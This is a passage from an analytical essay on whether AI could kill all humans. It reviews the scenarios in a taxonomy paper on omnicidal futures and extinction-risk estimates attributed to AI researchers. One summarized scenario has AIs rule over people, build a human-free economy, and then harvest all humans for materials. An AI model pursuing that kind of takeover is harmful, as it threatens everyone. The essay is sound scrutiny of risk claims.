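*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) mostly doesn't address the difficulty of killing every human. It defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sorts the possibilities by who intends it: nobody, a state, an institution, a few individuals, or an AI. It tells one story for each. In the first, robots take over the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve after the world abandons agriculture as an industry. People who grow their own food could survive that unless the machines also took their land. The stories about states and institutions end with the deaths of "almost all" or "most" humans, which could leave many millions alive.

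The other two stories come closer to answering the objection. In one, a small group of terrorists rehearses a worldwide attack in simulations until it has removed the points of failure. This at least addresses Gus's worry about execution, but Critch and Tsimerman still say only that "most or all" humans die. In the other, about an AI's own intentions, AIs first rule over contented survivors while building an economy that can run without people. They then harvest all living things, including humans, for fuel and building materials. That would kill everyone, and the slow preparation resembles Pascal's scenario.

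The best-known recent estimate came in September 2026 from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him putting the chance that AI kills all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade". Superforecasters in the XPT had put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 0.03%. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* (2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about future systems that improve themselves.

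Hubinger does not address dispersal in his statement. He says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which affects whether a powerful AI would turn on humanity, not whether it could find everyone. Others used looser wording. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks spoke of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Christiano's warning that "most people could die". Hubinger's ten-year horizon also leaves very little time for industrial side effects to cause extinction. In the illustration above, power use would have to start doubling every year almost immediately, so an estimate above 10% must rest mainly on an AI that kills people deliberately, or on even faster growth.
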